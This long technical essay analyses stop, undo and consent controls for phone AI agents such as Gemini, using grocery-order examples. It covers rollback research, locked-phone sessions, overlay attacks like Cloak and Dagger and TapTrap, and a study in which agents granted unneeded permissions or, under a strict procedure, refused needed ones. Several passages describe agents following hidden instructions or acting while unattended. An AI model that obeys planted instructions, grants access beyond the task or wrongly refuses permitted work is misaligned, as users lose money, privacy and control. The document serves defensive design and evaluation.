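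### Offsetting a step instead of erasing it

Database designers faced a similar problem with long transactions. A database can normally discard an unfinished transaction as if it had never happened, but this works badly for transactions that take hours and involve several firms. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a chain of small transactions, each paired with a compensating action that can offset it later. Cancelling a flight, for example, compensates for booking it.

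Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, applied this idea to AI agents. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, which leaves the user paying for a trip she can't take. RAC handles the failure outside the agent's own reasoning:

1. It records every action the agent takes, with the inputs and results.
2. When an action fails, it tries again if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative.
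3. If neither works, it goes through the record in reverse and finds the compensating action for each step. It takes details such as the confirmation number from the original result.
4. It runs these actions and tells the agent what it has undone.

The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the system always refused the third booking. A correct agent would then cancel the first two. RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system that plans compensation in advance, succeeded in one of three, and only in a version that Perera and colleagues had to repair. Two ordinary agents failed every time, although one had been told to clean up after failures. When the team repeated the test with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, all four failed all three runs. The ranking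 is uncertain with so few runs, but cleanup was clearly unreliable, even though the bookings were made up and each had a cancel function.

Compensation also has limits that a better model wouldn't remove. A cancellation may cost money, and a courier who gets a second message will still remember the first. Some actions have no compensating action. If RAC can't find one, it treats the original action as having had no side effects, which its designers call a simplification. Waghmare and Sufi's software takes the safer approach of putting any action it doesn't recognise in its most severe class.

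Compensation is harder on a phone because it takes more actions, and the user has just taken away the agent's ability to act. If she stopped it because it misread "twelve eggs" and added extra cartons, she may be happy to start a new session in which it removes them. If it had followed a hidden instruction, letting it back into the same app would be a bad idea, and she should undo the changes herself.

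How an agent operates an app also affects how easily its changes can be undone. Under Computer Control, software would have to work out what each tap changed, whereas an AppFunctions call names the function it uses. RAC lets developers note in a tool's description which other tool reverses it, and a grocer could similarly pair its function for adding items with one for removing them.

### What undo research has achieved

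Few researchers have built an undo for agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some way of rolling back in 27 of the 435 works it covered. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent knows and what it has changed in the world, and most of the difficulty lies in undoing the changes to the world. Software can always restore an agent's memory to an earlier point, but whether it can reverse those changes depends on the actions the agent took.

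Rolling back only the agent's memory can make matters worse. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that an agent restored from a checkpoint repeated a completed action in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without a restore. A phone agent returned to its state before checkout could pay twice because it no longer remembered the first payment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory and working environment together, and keeps notes from the abandoned attempt. This suits environments the system can restore, but it can't restore a grocer's server.

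*Task-State Governance* tested an undo feature across simulated apps for office work, messaging and media. Its software labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, the software shows which steps it can restore and which effects it can't. It restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two ordinary agents, tested in 3 and 5 trials, restored nothing because they had no rollback command.

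In the same paper's study with 37 participants, 11 rolled something back at least once when they had the undo, for a total of 17 rollbacks. With a chat interface, only 2 did so, 4 times in all. Of the 17 rollbacks, 13 came in tasks whose script didn't ask for one. The participants worked with a recording of an agent, so the study shows demand for an undo but not that it would work on live apps.

Another approach is to delay a task's outside effects. *Cordon* (2026) holds them back until it has checked the whole task against the user's current wishes. If she stops the task before then, nothing leaves the system, but afterwards its effects can only be compensated for. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) use a similar gate and report cleaner recovery from faults they caused deliberately. Android can't delay a tap this way without stalling the agent, which needs the app's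 response to choose its next step. But a shopping cart has much the same effect, since nobody picks or delivers the eggs until checkout.

A user might also skip the cleanup and just correct the agent. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents about 60% of the way through 165 web tasks, without resetting the websites. When the interruption corrected a mistake in the request, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, finished slightly more than half the tasks correctly. Newer models may do better, but a user who tells an agent "I meant one carton" should still check the cart.

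### One grocery order, stopped at six steps

In this example, the agent performs every step, including those that Google reserves for the user. The first four rows assume a typical grocery app. The last two use the cancellation terms on a help page from Instacart, an American grocery service whose shoppers collect and deliver the goods.

| The user stops the agent just after | What remains | Who can reverse it | Cost | By when |
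|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The grocery app gains access to her location | The permission | The user, in Android's settings | None | Any time, but the grocer may already have her location |
| 2. The agent fills the cart | Twelve cartons of eggs | The user, in the app | None | Before she next checks out |
| 3. The agent changes the delivery address | The new address, perhaps as the default | The user, if she knows the old one | None | Before the next order |
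| 4. The agent reserves a delivery slot | A slot in her name | The user or the grocer, unless it lapses by itself | Usually none | Before the grocer's deadline |
| 5. The agent places the order | An order, and a charge or a hold on her card | The grocer, when she cancels | No fee mentioned | Before a shopper accepts the order |
| 6. The agent tells the shopper, who has accepted, to leave the bags next door | The order, the charge and the message | The grocer can cancel the order; she can only correct the message | Possibly $15 | Before delivery, and through customer support once shopping has started |

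In the first four rows, the user can undo the agent's work without anyone's agreement and probably at no charge. Once the agent has placed the order, she depends on the grocer to cancel it, and she has only until someone accepts the job. She can't know in advance whether that will take thirty seconds or ten minutes.

Customers have even less time to cancel some goods. Instacart doesn't let them cancel cakes, catering orders or sliced deli meat in the last 24 to 48 hours before the order is due, depending on the shop. If the agent orders a cake for tomorrow, the order may be final as soon as it is placed.

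Restaurant meals can cost more to cancel. According to DoorDash's *How do I cancel my order?*, customers generally get a full refund only if the restaurant hasn't confirmed the order and no courier has been assigned. They get a partial refund if one of these has happened and nothing if both have. Stopping the agent a few minutes late could therefore cost the full price of a $40 meal. DoorDash also reserves the right to decide each case as it sees fit.

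*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes standard processes for undoing what agents do, which could spare users from learning each firm's rules. It also warns that users might then watch their agents less carefully. Even with such processes, a firm can reverse only what it controls, such as a charge, and not a trip the shopper has already made.

### Putting the steps in a better order

An agent should first take the steps that are easy to reverse and leave the commit point until last, so that stopping it at most moments does the user no harm. Gemini follows this rule by handing over to the user at checkout. 9to5Google reported that the handover comes with a strong vibration and a notification, which give the user a good chance to check the cart before she pays.

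The order of the earlier steps also affects what a stopped task leaves behind. Suppose the agent needs five minutes to fill the cart, half a minute to change the address and half a minute to reach the checkout page. If it changes the address first, the new address is in place for 5.5 of the 6 minutes, so a stop at a random moment leaves it behind 92% of the time. If it fills the cart first, the new address is in place for only the last half minute, and the chance falls to 8%.

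Some apps won't allow this, because they need the address to show which goods are in stock. The agent can then look for an option that applies only to this order and leave the account's default address unchanged. Similarly, it can choose "Only this time" for a permission, or save a message as a draft until the user has read it.

### The list the user needs after a stop

Google's help page explains how to stop a task but doesn't mention any list of the changes the task made. Users can't be expected to remember them, particularly if they were reading email while the agent worked. In *Task-State Governance*, people using the chat interface were on average 71% confident that they knew what the agent had changed and was still trying to do, but only 9 of their 20 sets of answers were fully correct. With a panel that showed the state of each app, 12 of 21 sets were fully correct, and confidence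 was about the same. The samples are too small to prove that the panel helped, but the results are a good reason not to rely on memory.

If the user stopped the grocery order after the fourth step, a useful report could read:

- **Order:** none found on the app's order page at 6:14 p.m.
- **Delivery slot:** reserved for Saturday at 10 a.m. The app doesn't show when the reservation ends.
- **Address:** changed from 12 Mill Lane to 9 Station Road, with a button to open the address page.
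- **Cart:** twelve cartons of eggs added. The milk was already there.
- **Location:** the grocery app may now use it, with a button to withdraw the permission.

The order comes first because it has the shortest deadline. Any link to cancel it belongs at the top, above anything she can fix next week.

To offer the old address, the phone has to save it before the agent changes it. The last screenshot before the change would usually contain it. The phone could store these screenshots locally and delete them after a few days, because they also show where the user lives and what she buys.

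The agent can write the descriptions, but as with its captions, the user needs to see Android's own evidence beside them, in this case the saved screenshots and any permissions granted during the session.

Sometimes the outcome of a stopped task is unknown. If the user taps "Stop" just after the agent has tapped "Place order", Android may close the virtual display before the grocer's response appears. The report should then list the order as possibly placed and open the app's order page on the user's real screen, so the user can check it before a shopper accepts the order.

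## Running while the phone is locked or the user is away

A user may ask Gemini to order groceries and then put her phone in her bag. While it's there, she can't see the live view or the chip, or reach the stop button. What the agent can still do depends on whether the phone is locked and where the agent runs.

| Situation | What she can see | How she can stop the agent | Does locking the phone affect it? |
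|---|---|---|---|
| She is using another app | The notification and perhaps the chip | "Stop task" in the notification | The phone isn't locked |
| The phone is locked and the agent runs on it | Whatever the lock screen shows | A button on the lock screen, if it works there | Probably, depending on a setting |
| The agent runs in the cloud | Whatever the service reports | A command that reaches the server | No |

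### Starting a session on a locked phone

Android won't open a Computer Control session while the phone is locked, and the assistant gets an error instead. Komsiyski's *Check isDeviceLocked instead of isKeyguardLocked* describes this error as temporary, so the assistant can try again later.

That code change also narrowed the rule. Android used to check whether the lock screen was showing, and now checks whether the phone is actually locked. On a phone without a PIN or other secure lock, where anyone can swipe the lock screen away, an assistant can now start a session even while the lock screen is showing.

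On a phone with a PIN, the rule stops a hidden instruction from opening the grocery app at 3 a.m. But the assistant can repeat the request when the user unlocks her phone in the morning, and if she once chose "Always allow", Android won't show her a permission prompt. To prevent this, the assistant could discard refused requests after a few minutes.

### A session that is already open

The public code and documentation don't make clear what happens when the phone locks during a session. The lock check applies when a session is created. utzcoz doesn't list locking among the events that close a session, although the system can also end one itself.

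If Android leaves the session open, whether the agent can keep working depends on the virtual display's lock setting. By default, a virtual device locks and unlocks with the phone's own screen, according to Sargent's *Rename LOCK_STATE_ALWAYS_LOCKED to LOCK_STATE_DEFAULT*. With that default, the agent would probably be unable to see the grocery app and have to wait until the user unlocks her phone.

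However, an assistant can request a virtual display that always stays unlocked. This option is off by default in e Foundation's copy of the code. Windows on such a display stay "visible and interactive" behind the lock screen, according to Komsiyski's *Respect always unlocked displays when keyguard is shown*. A test in Lee's *Always initialize FLAG_ALWAYS_UNLOCKED DCs unlocked* checks that the phone's main display is locked while the virtual one isn't. With this option, an agent could keep shopping while the locked phone is in the user's bag.

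It is unclear whether Gemini uses the option. According to Sargent's change, always-unlocked virtual devices require a special permission, but the Computer Control code doesn't show whether the assistant needs it too.

Google may be planning to openly offer automation on locked phones. In July, Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported unreleased text about letting apps see and operate other apps "even if the screen is locked", after the user confirms a PIN. This suggests that such automation wasn't generally available then. But the text also mentions pairing an app with the user's devices, so it may be about a laptop that operates a phone.

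An evaluator can test whether an agent keeps working while a particular phone is locked by asking it to add twenty items to an online shopping cart and opening the same cart on a laptop. The evaluator locks the phone after the agent adds the second item, then watches the cart on the laptop for five minutes before unlocking the phone.

| What the evaluator sees | What probably happened | What it means for a forgotten session |
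|---|---|---|
| The cart keeps filling | The session continued | It needs a time limit |
| The cart stops filling, then continues after unlocking | The session stalled | It could resume the next morning |
| The cart stops filling, and the task has ended | The session closed | Locking the phone ends it |

A stalled session could surprise the user most, because she may have bought the groceries elsewhere by the time she unlocks her phone and the agent resumes.

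### Tasks that start later

Google's help page gives "Schedule a ride for tomorrow" as an example request for Gemini. The agent books the ride immediately and the ride company keeps the booking, so no agent has to run the next day. Google says that automations begin with the user's command, and it doesn't describe a way to schedule screen automation itself.

If an assistant offered to order groceries every Friday at 7 a.m., the lock rule would stop it from doing so when the phone was locked. It could instead prepare the list overnight and ask the user to start the session when she next unlocks her phone.

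AppFunctions may not have this limit. Android's record of function calls has a label for tasks the user scheduled, so its designers evidently expected such tasks. utzcoz describes checks on the caller's identity and permissions, the employer's policy and whether the function is enabled, but none on whether the phone is locked. A scheduled call could therefore run on a locked phone without showing anything on the screen. A grocer that offers an ordering function could block it until the user unlocks her phone.

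### In a pocket or in a thief's hand

Android already ends ordinary screen capture when the phone locks. Applying the same rule to agents would be simple and safe, but it would interrupt legitimate work. The developer of an app that shows the phone's screen on a monitor complained on Google Issue Tracker that the capture rule "completely breaks our app", because phones inevitably sleep while people work on and off. Similarly, a user whose agent needed ten minutes to order groceries would have to keep touching her phone to stop it from locking.

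That would take away much of the appeal of background work. But Google promises only that users can keep using their phones during a task, not that they can lock the phone and leave.

A thief can't see the virtual display or open a new session on a phone locked with a PIN, but might influence a session that is already running, for example by telling Gemini to send the groceries to another address. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* says that Gemini can answer general questions and reply to messages in notifications while the phone is locked. The user must opt in to allow calls and texts, and must unlock the phone for requests involving personal content, such as reading her calendar. The page doesn't mention screen automation.

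The Android Open Source Project's *Lock screen* requires a locked device to conceal information on all its displays. A virtual display that nobody can see meets the aim of that rule, as long as the assistant doesn't put pictures from it on the lock screen.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent continue only with steps that the user can easily reverse, in apps she has already allowed. The agent could keep adding groceries to the cart, but it would wait until she unlocked the phone to change the address or send a message. Android could enforce that limit only if the grocer labelled the sensitive buttons. Without labels, closing the session when the phone locks is safer for a banking app, while a grocery app's session might continue for a few minutes.

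### What the lock screen should show and allow

The lock screen could show "Gemini is using an app", how long the session has lasted and a stop button. Anyone holding the phone can read this screen, so details such as an order's items, address and total should stay hidden until the user unlocks the phone. The app's name should stay hidden too, since it could reveal that the user has a clinic's app or a dating app.

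The lock screen should let anyone reduce what the agent can do, but let only the owner increase it. Anyone could stop the agent without unlocking the phone, but viewing the task, answering a question, approving a step, taking control or resuming would require unlocking it.

There are good reasons to let anyone stop the agent without unlocking the phone. The owner may be driving and ask a passenger to do it, or her hands may be too wet for the fingerprint reader. Gemini can already stop alarms and timers on a locked phone. A stranger holding the phone can usually switch it off, which also stops an agent running on it.

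The drawback is that someone could stop a task the owner needs, such as booking a ride to the airport, or the button could get pressed in her pocket. Android could limit the damage by freezing the agent's input instead of closing the session. When the owner unlocks her phone, she would see that someone had stopped the task at 6:10 p.m. and could continue or end it. If she didn't return before the session's time limit, Android would close the session. A mistaken stop would then usually only delay the task, though a delay in booking the ride could still make her miss her flight.

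Google has been reconsidering what people can do on a locked phone. In June, Android Authority found signs of an option to block all the quick toggles except the flashlight. By August, newer code restricted only Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile data and airplane mode, according to its article *Google is rethinking how Quick Settings tiles behave on locked phones (again)* (2026). A thief could use these four toggles to cut a stolen phone off from its owner. An agent's stop button doesn't carry that risk, so Android could leave it available on a locked phone, like the flashlight.

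Blocking airplane mode would also remove a crude emergency stop. Gemini does its processing in the cloud, so it can't choose its next tap without a connection. Google doesn't say whether "Stop task" in the notification works while the phone is locked. An evaluator should test this, including with notifications hidden from the lock screen.

### When the agent runs in the cloud

Gemini Spark runs on Google's computers, so Android's lock rules don't apply to it. According to Android Authority, a user can have it gather data from several documents, draft an email, and schedule tasks and emails. Putting the phone in airplane mode doesn't stop a cloud agent and may keep the user from reaching it.

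Gemini Agent, Google's agent for tasks in a web browser, can run scheduled actions while the user is offline. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that the user may then be unable to stop an unintended task. For example, a user might schedule an email to her landlord for 2 p.m., then realise on a plane at 1:50 that it gives the wrong moving date. Without a connection, she may be unable to cancel it before it is sent.

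The server has to enforce the time limit for an agent that works while the phone is locked or the user is away. If the user allowed the agent to work until 6 p.m., the server would end its access then, even if her phone was unreachable. She also needs to be able to stop the agent from any device where she can sign in, because her phone may be lost or stolen. When she taps "Stop" on the phone, it should show "Stop sent" until the server confirms that the agent has stopped. If it showed "Stopped" straight away, she might put the phone down while the agent kept working.

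The server could also hold back emails and purchases until the user confirms them. Google says that Spark's safety controls check for explicit consent before high-stakes actions, according to Android Authority. If these controls work reliably, such an action waits until the user returns, and she can still prevent it. Checking that her phone is online would be a poor substitute, because she may not be looking at it.

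### Calm Agent

Jin and colleagues designed *Calm Agent* for people who give an agent a few seconds of attention while it works for minutes or hours. The user can describe a goal in words, change something with a button, or glance at the task's progress. All three draw on one stored record of the goal, its limits, the current state, the available actions and what has happened so far. A user returning to a grocery order could check its progress without reading through the chat.

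Orvlet, a desktop prototype, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with its status and main action. If nothing needs attention for three seconds, the label fades to partly transparent. This suits background music, one of the examples given for the prototype, but it suits an agent in a grocery app less well because people already miss small, still marks, and someone who has walked away can't see a label on a desktop.

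Two of their rules would also work well on phones. The interface should show when the agent is unsure of the current state. A button should also keep its meaning between visits, so "Stop" shouldn't change to "Continue" in the same place while the user is away.

*Calm Agent* includes no user study. It relies on reasoning and on examples such as clocks, share prices and music, none of which involves spending money or sending a message. Jin and colleagues also leave open how an agent should decide when to interrupt, and how to handle several agents that need answers at once.

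### Lights, watches and vibration

The Pixel 11 Pro, Pro XL and Pro Fold have a light on the back that can signal to a user whose phone is lying face down. According to Financial Express (2026), the November update made it light up when a favourite contact sends a text through Google Messages. The update also added features to Pixel watches, but the list of new features doesn't include any light or watch signals for agents.

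A light on the back of the phone could show that the agent needs the user, but not why, and she wouldn't see it if the phone were in a bag. It would be most useful if it lit up only when the agent was waiting for an answer.

A watch would do more, since it can vibrate and show a sentence and a stop button. It could also accept a simple answer, such as which eggs to buy, if it was unlocked and on the user's wrist. Its screen is too small for checking a whole cart, so payments should stay on the phone. A watch that mirrors phone notifications may already show some of Gemini's. An evaluator should check which ones arrive and whether "Stop task" works on the watch.

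The vibration at Gemini's checkout handover needs no extra hardware. A user may feel it through a pocket but probably not from another room.

### When nobody answers

An agent that gets no answer can wait, give up or continue with a safe default. Suppose an agent ordering groceries finds that the usual eggs are sold out, and at 6:04 p.m. it asks the user which others she wants. Her phone stays locked in her bag until 7:30, but the grocer stops taking orders for tonight's delivery at 7:00. We assume the session can continue while the phone is locked.

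| Rule | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The session stays open for 86 minutes, then the agent uses her answer | Long access to her account, and prices may have changed |
| Expire after 10 minutes | The session closes at 6:14 | A half-full cart, and she has to ask again |
| Take a safe default | The agent leaves out the eggs and fills the rest of the cart | No eggs, unless she notices they are missing |

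She misses tonight's delivery under all three rules because she has to pay for the order herself. This is the drawback of not treating her silence as consent. A vibration on her wrist at 6:04 could have prevented it. An advance instruction, such as "any free-range eggs under $6", could also have prevented it if she had been free to check out before 7:00.

Whether a default is safe depends on the item. Leaving out eggs is a small nuisance, but leaving out baby formula may be a bigger problem. The agent could ask about essential items before it starts, while the user is still looking at her phone. It should also list every default it used at the top of the summary she sees at checkout.

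A better rule for many tasks is to end the session but leave the agent's question on the phone. Google's announcement shows a notification reading "Finish up your task" with a button that opens DoorDash, where the order is waiting. The agent no longer needs access to DoorDash at that point. It could handle the question about eggs similarly, by saving its place and giving up its access at 6:14. When the user answered at 7:30, the tap that answered the question could also give consent for a new session.

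Some questions can't wait until the user next unlocks her phone, such as when a driver is outside and asks where she is. Jin and colleagues note that grouping questions reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent one. The agent could therefore group its questions about brands and send the driver's question immediately.

They also warn that someone who ignores a notification doesn't necessarily want to stop being asked. If a user leaves three questions unanswered, perhaps because she was driving, an agent that learns from her habits shouldn't conclude that it may decide for itself the fourth time.

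## Protecting indicators and permission dialogs from other apps and from the agent

A consent dialog protects the user only if she can read it properly and answers it herself. Another app can cover the dialog or press its buttons, and an agent that operates the screen can press them too.

### How another app can interfere

An overlay can disguise a dialog. For example, a flashlight app could cover the text of a permission request with a battery warning but leave the buttons visible. A user who taps "Allow" to dismiss the warning would then give an agent access to her grocery app. An overlay can also hide a control, such as the "Stop task" button in Gemini's live view.

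Android layers ordinary overlays underneath the status bar, so they can't cover an agent's chip there. Apps with accessibility access can draw over the status bar, and some do so for harmless reasons. Android Authority tested one called dynamicSpot, which imitates the Dynamic Island at the top of an iPhone's screen. An app like this could cover the chip by accident.

An accessibility service can also press a button without the user touching the phone.

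### Cloak and Dagger

*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) showed that an app with permission to draw overlays and press buttons can use the overlays to hide what its button presses do. An app that can only draw overlays can't tell how the user responds to them, while one that can only press buttons can't hide the results.

The researchers tested this on 20 people, who used a demonstration app and then logged in to Facebook with a test account. Meanwhile, the app tricked them into switching on its accessibility service, installed a second app with every permission and stole the test password. Nobody suspected an attack, although each person also did the same tasks without the attack. Two people noticed graphical glitches but didn't know what they meant. Even after the researchers revealed that the app was malicious and handed them the phone, nobody could work out what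 it had done.

At the time, Android automatically granted the overlay permission to apps from the Play Store. Fratantonio and colleagues believed Google had kept this rule because popular apps such as Facebook and Uber relied on overlays. Of 4,455 top apps, 454 requested the permission.

Google acknowledged the problems, but the attacks still worked on Android 7.1.2 in June 2017, according to a copy of the project's website published by Zeus News (2017). The researchers had warned that a simple patch would not fix the problems, because most of the attacks exploited Android's design rather than a bug. Google's later defences each address part of the problem.

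### TapTrap

*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trick users that needs neither permission. It exploits the animation that Android plays when one screen replaces another. A malicious app opens a second screen but keeps it transparent, so the user still sees the first screen while her taps land on the second. TU Wien Informatics gives the example of a game in which the player taps little bugs while unknowingly operating a browser she can't see.

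Defences against overlays didn't help against the attack, because it doesn't use an overlay. All 20 people in a user test missed at least one version of it. The researchers also checked 99,705 apps from the Play store. They found no sign that any used the attack, but 76.3% were vulnerable to it.

Google appears to have fixed TapTrap in December 2025. Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) lists fixes for two flaws, CVE-2025-48621 and CVE-2025-48639, that affected Android 13 to 16. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48621* (2025) places the first in Android's code for screen transitions. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025) places the second in the same code and says it could lead a user to grant permissions unknowingly. The bulletin doesn't mention TapTrap, so the connection is an inference from the matching code and effect. Google later withdrew several fixes from the bulletin, some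 because they were incomplete, but kept these two.

The same bulletin fixed a separate flaw, described in Debian's *CVE-2025-48597*, that let an overlay trick users into accepting a permission. A phone that stopped receiving updates in November 2025 has none of these fixes, so anyone judging a phone's dialogs should first check its security patch level in the settings.

### Ignoring taps on a covered window

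Android flags any tap that passes through another app's window before reaching a button, so the app that owns the button can discard the tap. By 2017, Android was discarding such taps on the switches that control permissions and accessibility services. App developers can turn on the same filter with one line of code.

The filter checks only the path of the tap, so it won't react to an overlay that hides the explanation but leaves the button uncovered, like the flashlight app's battery warning. Fratantonio and colleagues concluded that their deception would work even if the filter worked perfectly. They recommended that Android also refuse taps if anything had covered a sensitive screen in the previous few seconds, which would give the user time to read the uncovered screen.

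Ignoring taps on a button while something covers it suits "Allow" better than "Stop". A malicious app can disable a stop button filtered this way by covering it, and so can a harmless app that dims the screen at night. Since an accidental stop does little harm, a stop button should accept taps even when covered. According to utzcoz, Android filters touches on all of Computer Control's consent and warning screens. These include the launch warning, whose "Stop" button might therefore fail when the user needs it.

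### Hiding overlays on sensitive screens

Fratantonio and colleagues also proposed letting developers mark a button, a screen or a whole app as sensitive. Android would stop displaying other apps' overlays while the user was looking at it. Those apps would keep running as if their overlays were visible, so they wouldn't crash. Since Android 12, an app can have Android hide other apps' overlays while its own window is open.

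For a consent dialog, hiding other apps' overlays is better than filtering taps, since the user can read the whole text and doesn't have to wonder why "Allow" isn't working. Hiding overlays would also suit a stop button, which could stay visible and keep accepting taps.

The drawback is that some overlays are useful. In 2017, the password manager LastPass drew one over login pages, offering to fill in the password. The researchers' solution was a pop-up with a fixed layout that Android itself draws. The pop-up names the app responsible for it and dims the rest of the screen. An agent's questions could use the same design, which would make it harder for a malicious app to pass off its own window as a question from Gemini.

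### Closing buttons to accessibility services

Android 16 added a defence against apps that use the accessibility facility to read the screen or press buttons. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) explains that a developer can mark part of a screen as sensitive. Android then blocks accessibility services from reading or operating that part unless they are declared as accessibility tools, so screen readers continue to work.

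A developer could falsely declare that an app is an accessibility tool. Google says the Play store rejects such apps and Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, blocks them on users' phones. Only the scanner applies to apps from outside the store.

Developers who already filter taps on covered windows get this protection automatically. Manuel and Clifford recommend either setting for login pages, payments and personal data. The banking company Revolut had built its own protection against accessibility malware, and one of its engineers welcomed the chance to gradually move away from it.

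This setting lets a grocer protect the commit point by marking "Place order" as sensitive. An agent that uses an accessibility service then can't press the button, even if it has accepted a hidden instruction. Google doesn't say the setting affects Computer Control, which sends touches through a software touchscreen instead, so Gemini could probably still press the button.

### What Advanced Protection removes

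Advanced Protection applies to the whole phone, whereas marking buttons depends on each app's developer. In the second test version of Android 17, switching it on blocked new grants of accessibility access to other apps and revoked existing ones, according to Android Authority. Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* listed the change among Android's new protections in May 2026.

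This would end the forgotten accessibility grant that otherwise stays on indefinitely. It has three important limits:

- The user has to switch the mode on. In an earlier test version, Android Authority found that with the mode off, she could still give accessibility access to any app.
- Removing accessibility access doesn't stop ordinary overlays, and TapTrap needed no permission at all.
- Computer Control has its own permission, so an approved assistant presumably keeps its access.

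For phones without the mode, Google is expanding a system that monitors apps for suspicious behaviour, including abuse of accessibility permissions. Privacy Guides reports that Google can send new detection rules to phones as threats emerge. Such a system can catch a misbehaving app only after the user has given it access.

### How Computer Control guards its dialogs

Besides filtering touches, Computer Control converts any HTML in the agent's name to ordinary characters before showing the name in the consent dialog. HTML, the formatting code used in web pages, might otherwise change how the dialog looks or make part of the name resemble Android's own text. An app can still choose a misleading name in plain letters, but only approved assistants can open the dialog.

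If the filter on these dialogs is the one Manuel and Clifford describe, Android 16 and later also block accessibility services that aren't accessibility tools from accessing them. utzcoz doesn't mention this restriction, so an evaluator should test it with an automation app.

Android also bars agents from its permission screen. Suppose the grocery app asks for the user's location while Gemini is filling the cart. In utzcoz's reading of the code, Android always blocks the system app that shows this request from running in a Computer Control session, whichever target apps the user has approved, so the agent can't tap "Allow". It is unclear whether the request then appears on the user's real screen or she has to open the grocery app to find it.

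The bar covers Android's own permission requests, but not questions that the grocery app itself shows, such as whether it may share her purchases with advertisers. It also doesn't cover the rest of the phone's settings, which the limit on target apps has to protect. An evaluator should ask the agent to open the settings and switch on an accessibility service, and confirm that Android blocks the attempt.

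### When the agent answers the dialog

Agents that use other routes may encounter permission dialogs and answer them. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) is, to its researchers' knowledge, the first systematic test of how agents answer these dialogs.

The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite on 67 tasks, such as setting an alarm or adding a calendar event, in five apps. A realistic permission dialog appeared at the third step of each task. Each model did every task four times, once with a permission the task needed and three times with one it didn't, for a total of 1,072 trials.

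For the alarm, the clock app needed permission to send notifications but not to use the microphone, which it requested so that the user could stop alarms by voice. Three independent experts reviewed the requests, and for every unneeded one, a majority agreed that the agent should refuse or leave the decision to the user.

The researchers first gave the agents no advice about permissions. They then tried a one-sentence reminder to ask whether the task required the permission, and a four-step procedure that ended with refusing the permission if it wasn't strictly necessary.

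| Model | Needed, no advice | Needed, reminder | Needed, four steps | Unneeded, no advice | Unneeded, reminder | Unneeded, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

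The percentages are the share of requests that each agent granted. Without advice, every model granted at least a quarter of the unneeded permissions. At these rates, an agent that met one such request a day would grant between 8 and 21 in a 30-day month, and an app would keep each permission until someone revoked it.

The four-step procedure nearly eliminated unneeded grants, but mostly by making the agents refuse permissions, including needed ones. An alarm denied permission to send notifications, for example, may never alert the user. The procedure's results were also inconsistent. In a smaller test with eight calendar tasks, Doubao granted all eight needed permissions and none of the unneeded ones, but in the main test it granted only 14% of the needed calendar permissions.

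The agents' decisions depended heavily on which app the dialog named. During a calendar task, they granted 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar, but none of 32 otherwise identical requests from a music app, PiMusic. The task also mattered. When a request in the calendar's name sought access to the user's contacts for sharing playlists, an odd request during any task, the agents agreed in 43 of 56 trials during calendar tasks and 6 of 41 during music tasks. A familiar name can therefore get an unsuitable request approved, which is a good reason not to let the agent answer permission dialogs.

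The dialogs were artificial, and the researchers used only one agent framework. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions during a task, so an unsure agent could only refuse, leave the dialog or end the task. Newer models may do better. The results don't apply directly to Gemini under Computer Control, where Android keeps the agent away from these dialogs. But they show why that restriction is worth keeping, even though a user who is used to these dialogs may tap "Allow" as readily as an agent.

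The researchers suggest a separate layer that approves only well-tested, low-risk requests and passes the rest to the user, but they haven't tested it. Until someone does, sending every permission request to the user is safer, though this pauses the task.

### What narrower access costs

Google's narrow definition of an accessibility tool excludes automation tools, assistants, password managers, launchers and antivirus apps, according to The Hacker News (2026). Most of these weren't made for disabled users. In 2017, Fratantonio and colleagues found 24 top apps that used the accessibility service, none of them designed purely for people with disabilities. Several apps that used both the accessibility service and overlays had over a hundred million users.

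Some disabled people also depend on apps outside Google's categories. Someone with a tremor might use an automation app to turn twelve difficult taps into one. A phone version of Morae, the web agent built for blind and low-vision people, would be both an assistant and an accessibility aid. Users of such apps may have to choose between their aid and Advanced Protection, the phone's strongest security setting.

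The 2017 proposal would have been worse for disabled users because it barred every accessibility service from pressing sensitive buttons. A person who operates her phone with a switch couldn't have approved a payment, or stopped an agent if the developer had marked the stop button as sensitive. Android 16 avoids this by exempting declared accessibility tools.

Blocking automation apps from individual buttons is the better default, since an app can still sort photos or change the volume without being able to use the payment page. The stricter ban suits people at high risk of attack, provided they choose it. Google could make the ban less disruptive by letting a user exempt one app after a clear warning, with an expiry date on the exemption. Scammers who talk people through their settings could exploit this, so a one-day waiting period would also be sensible.

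### A checklist for indicators and dialogs

An evaluator can run these checks on a real phone with harmless test apps. If the agent can answer a dialog itself, the answer doesn't count as the user's consent, even if the dialog passes every other check.

| What to check | How to test it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent answer? | Have the target app ask for location during a session | The request waits for the user |
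| Can another app press "Allow"? | Try it with an automation app that isn't an accessibility tool | The press has no effect |
| Can an overlay change what she reads? | Cover the explanation but leave the buttons free | The overlay disappears, or "Allow" stops working and the phone explains why |
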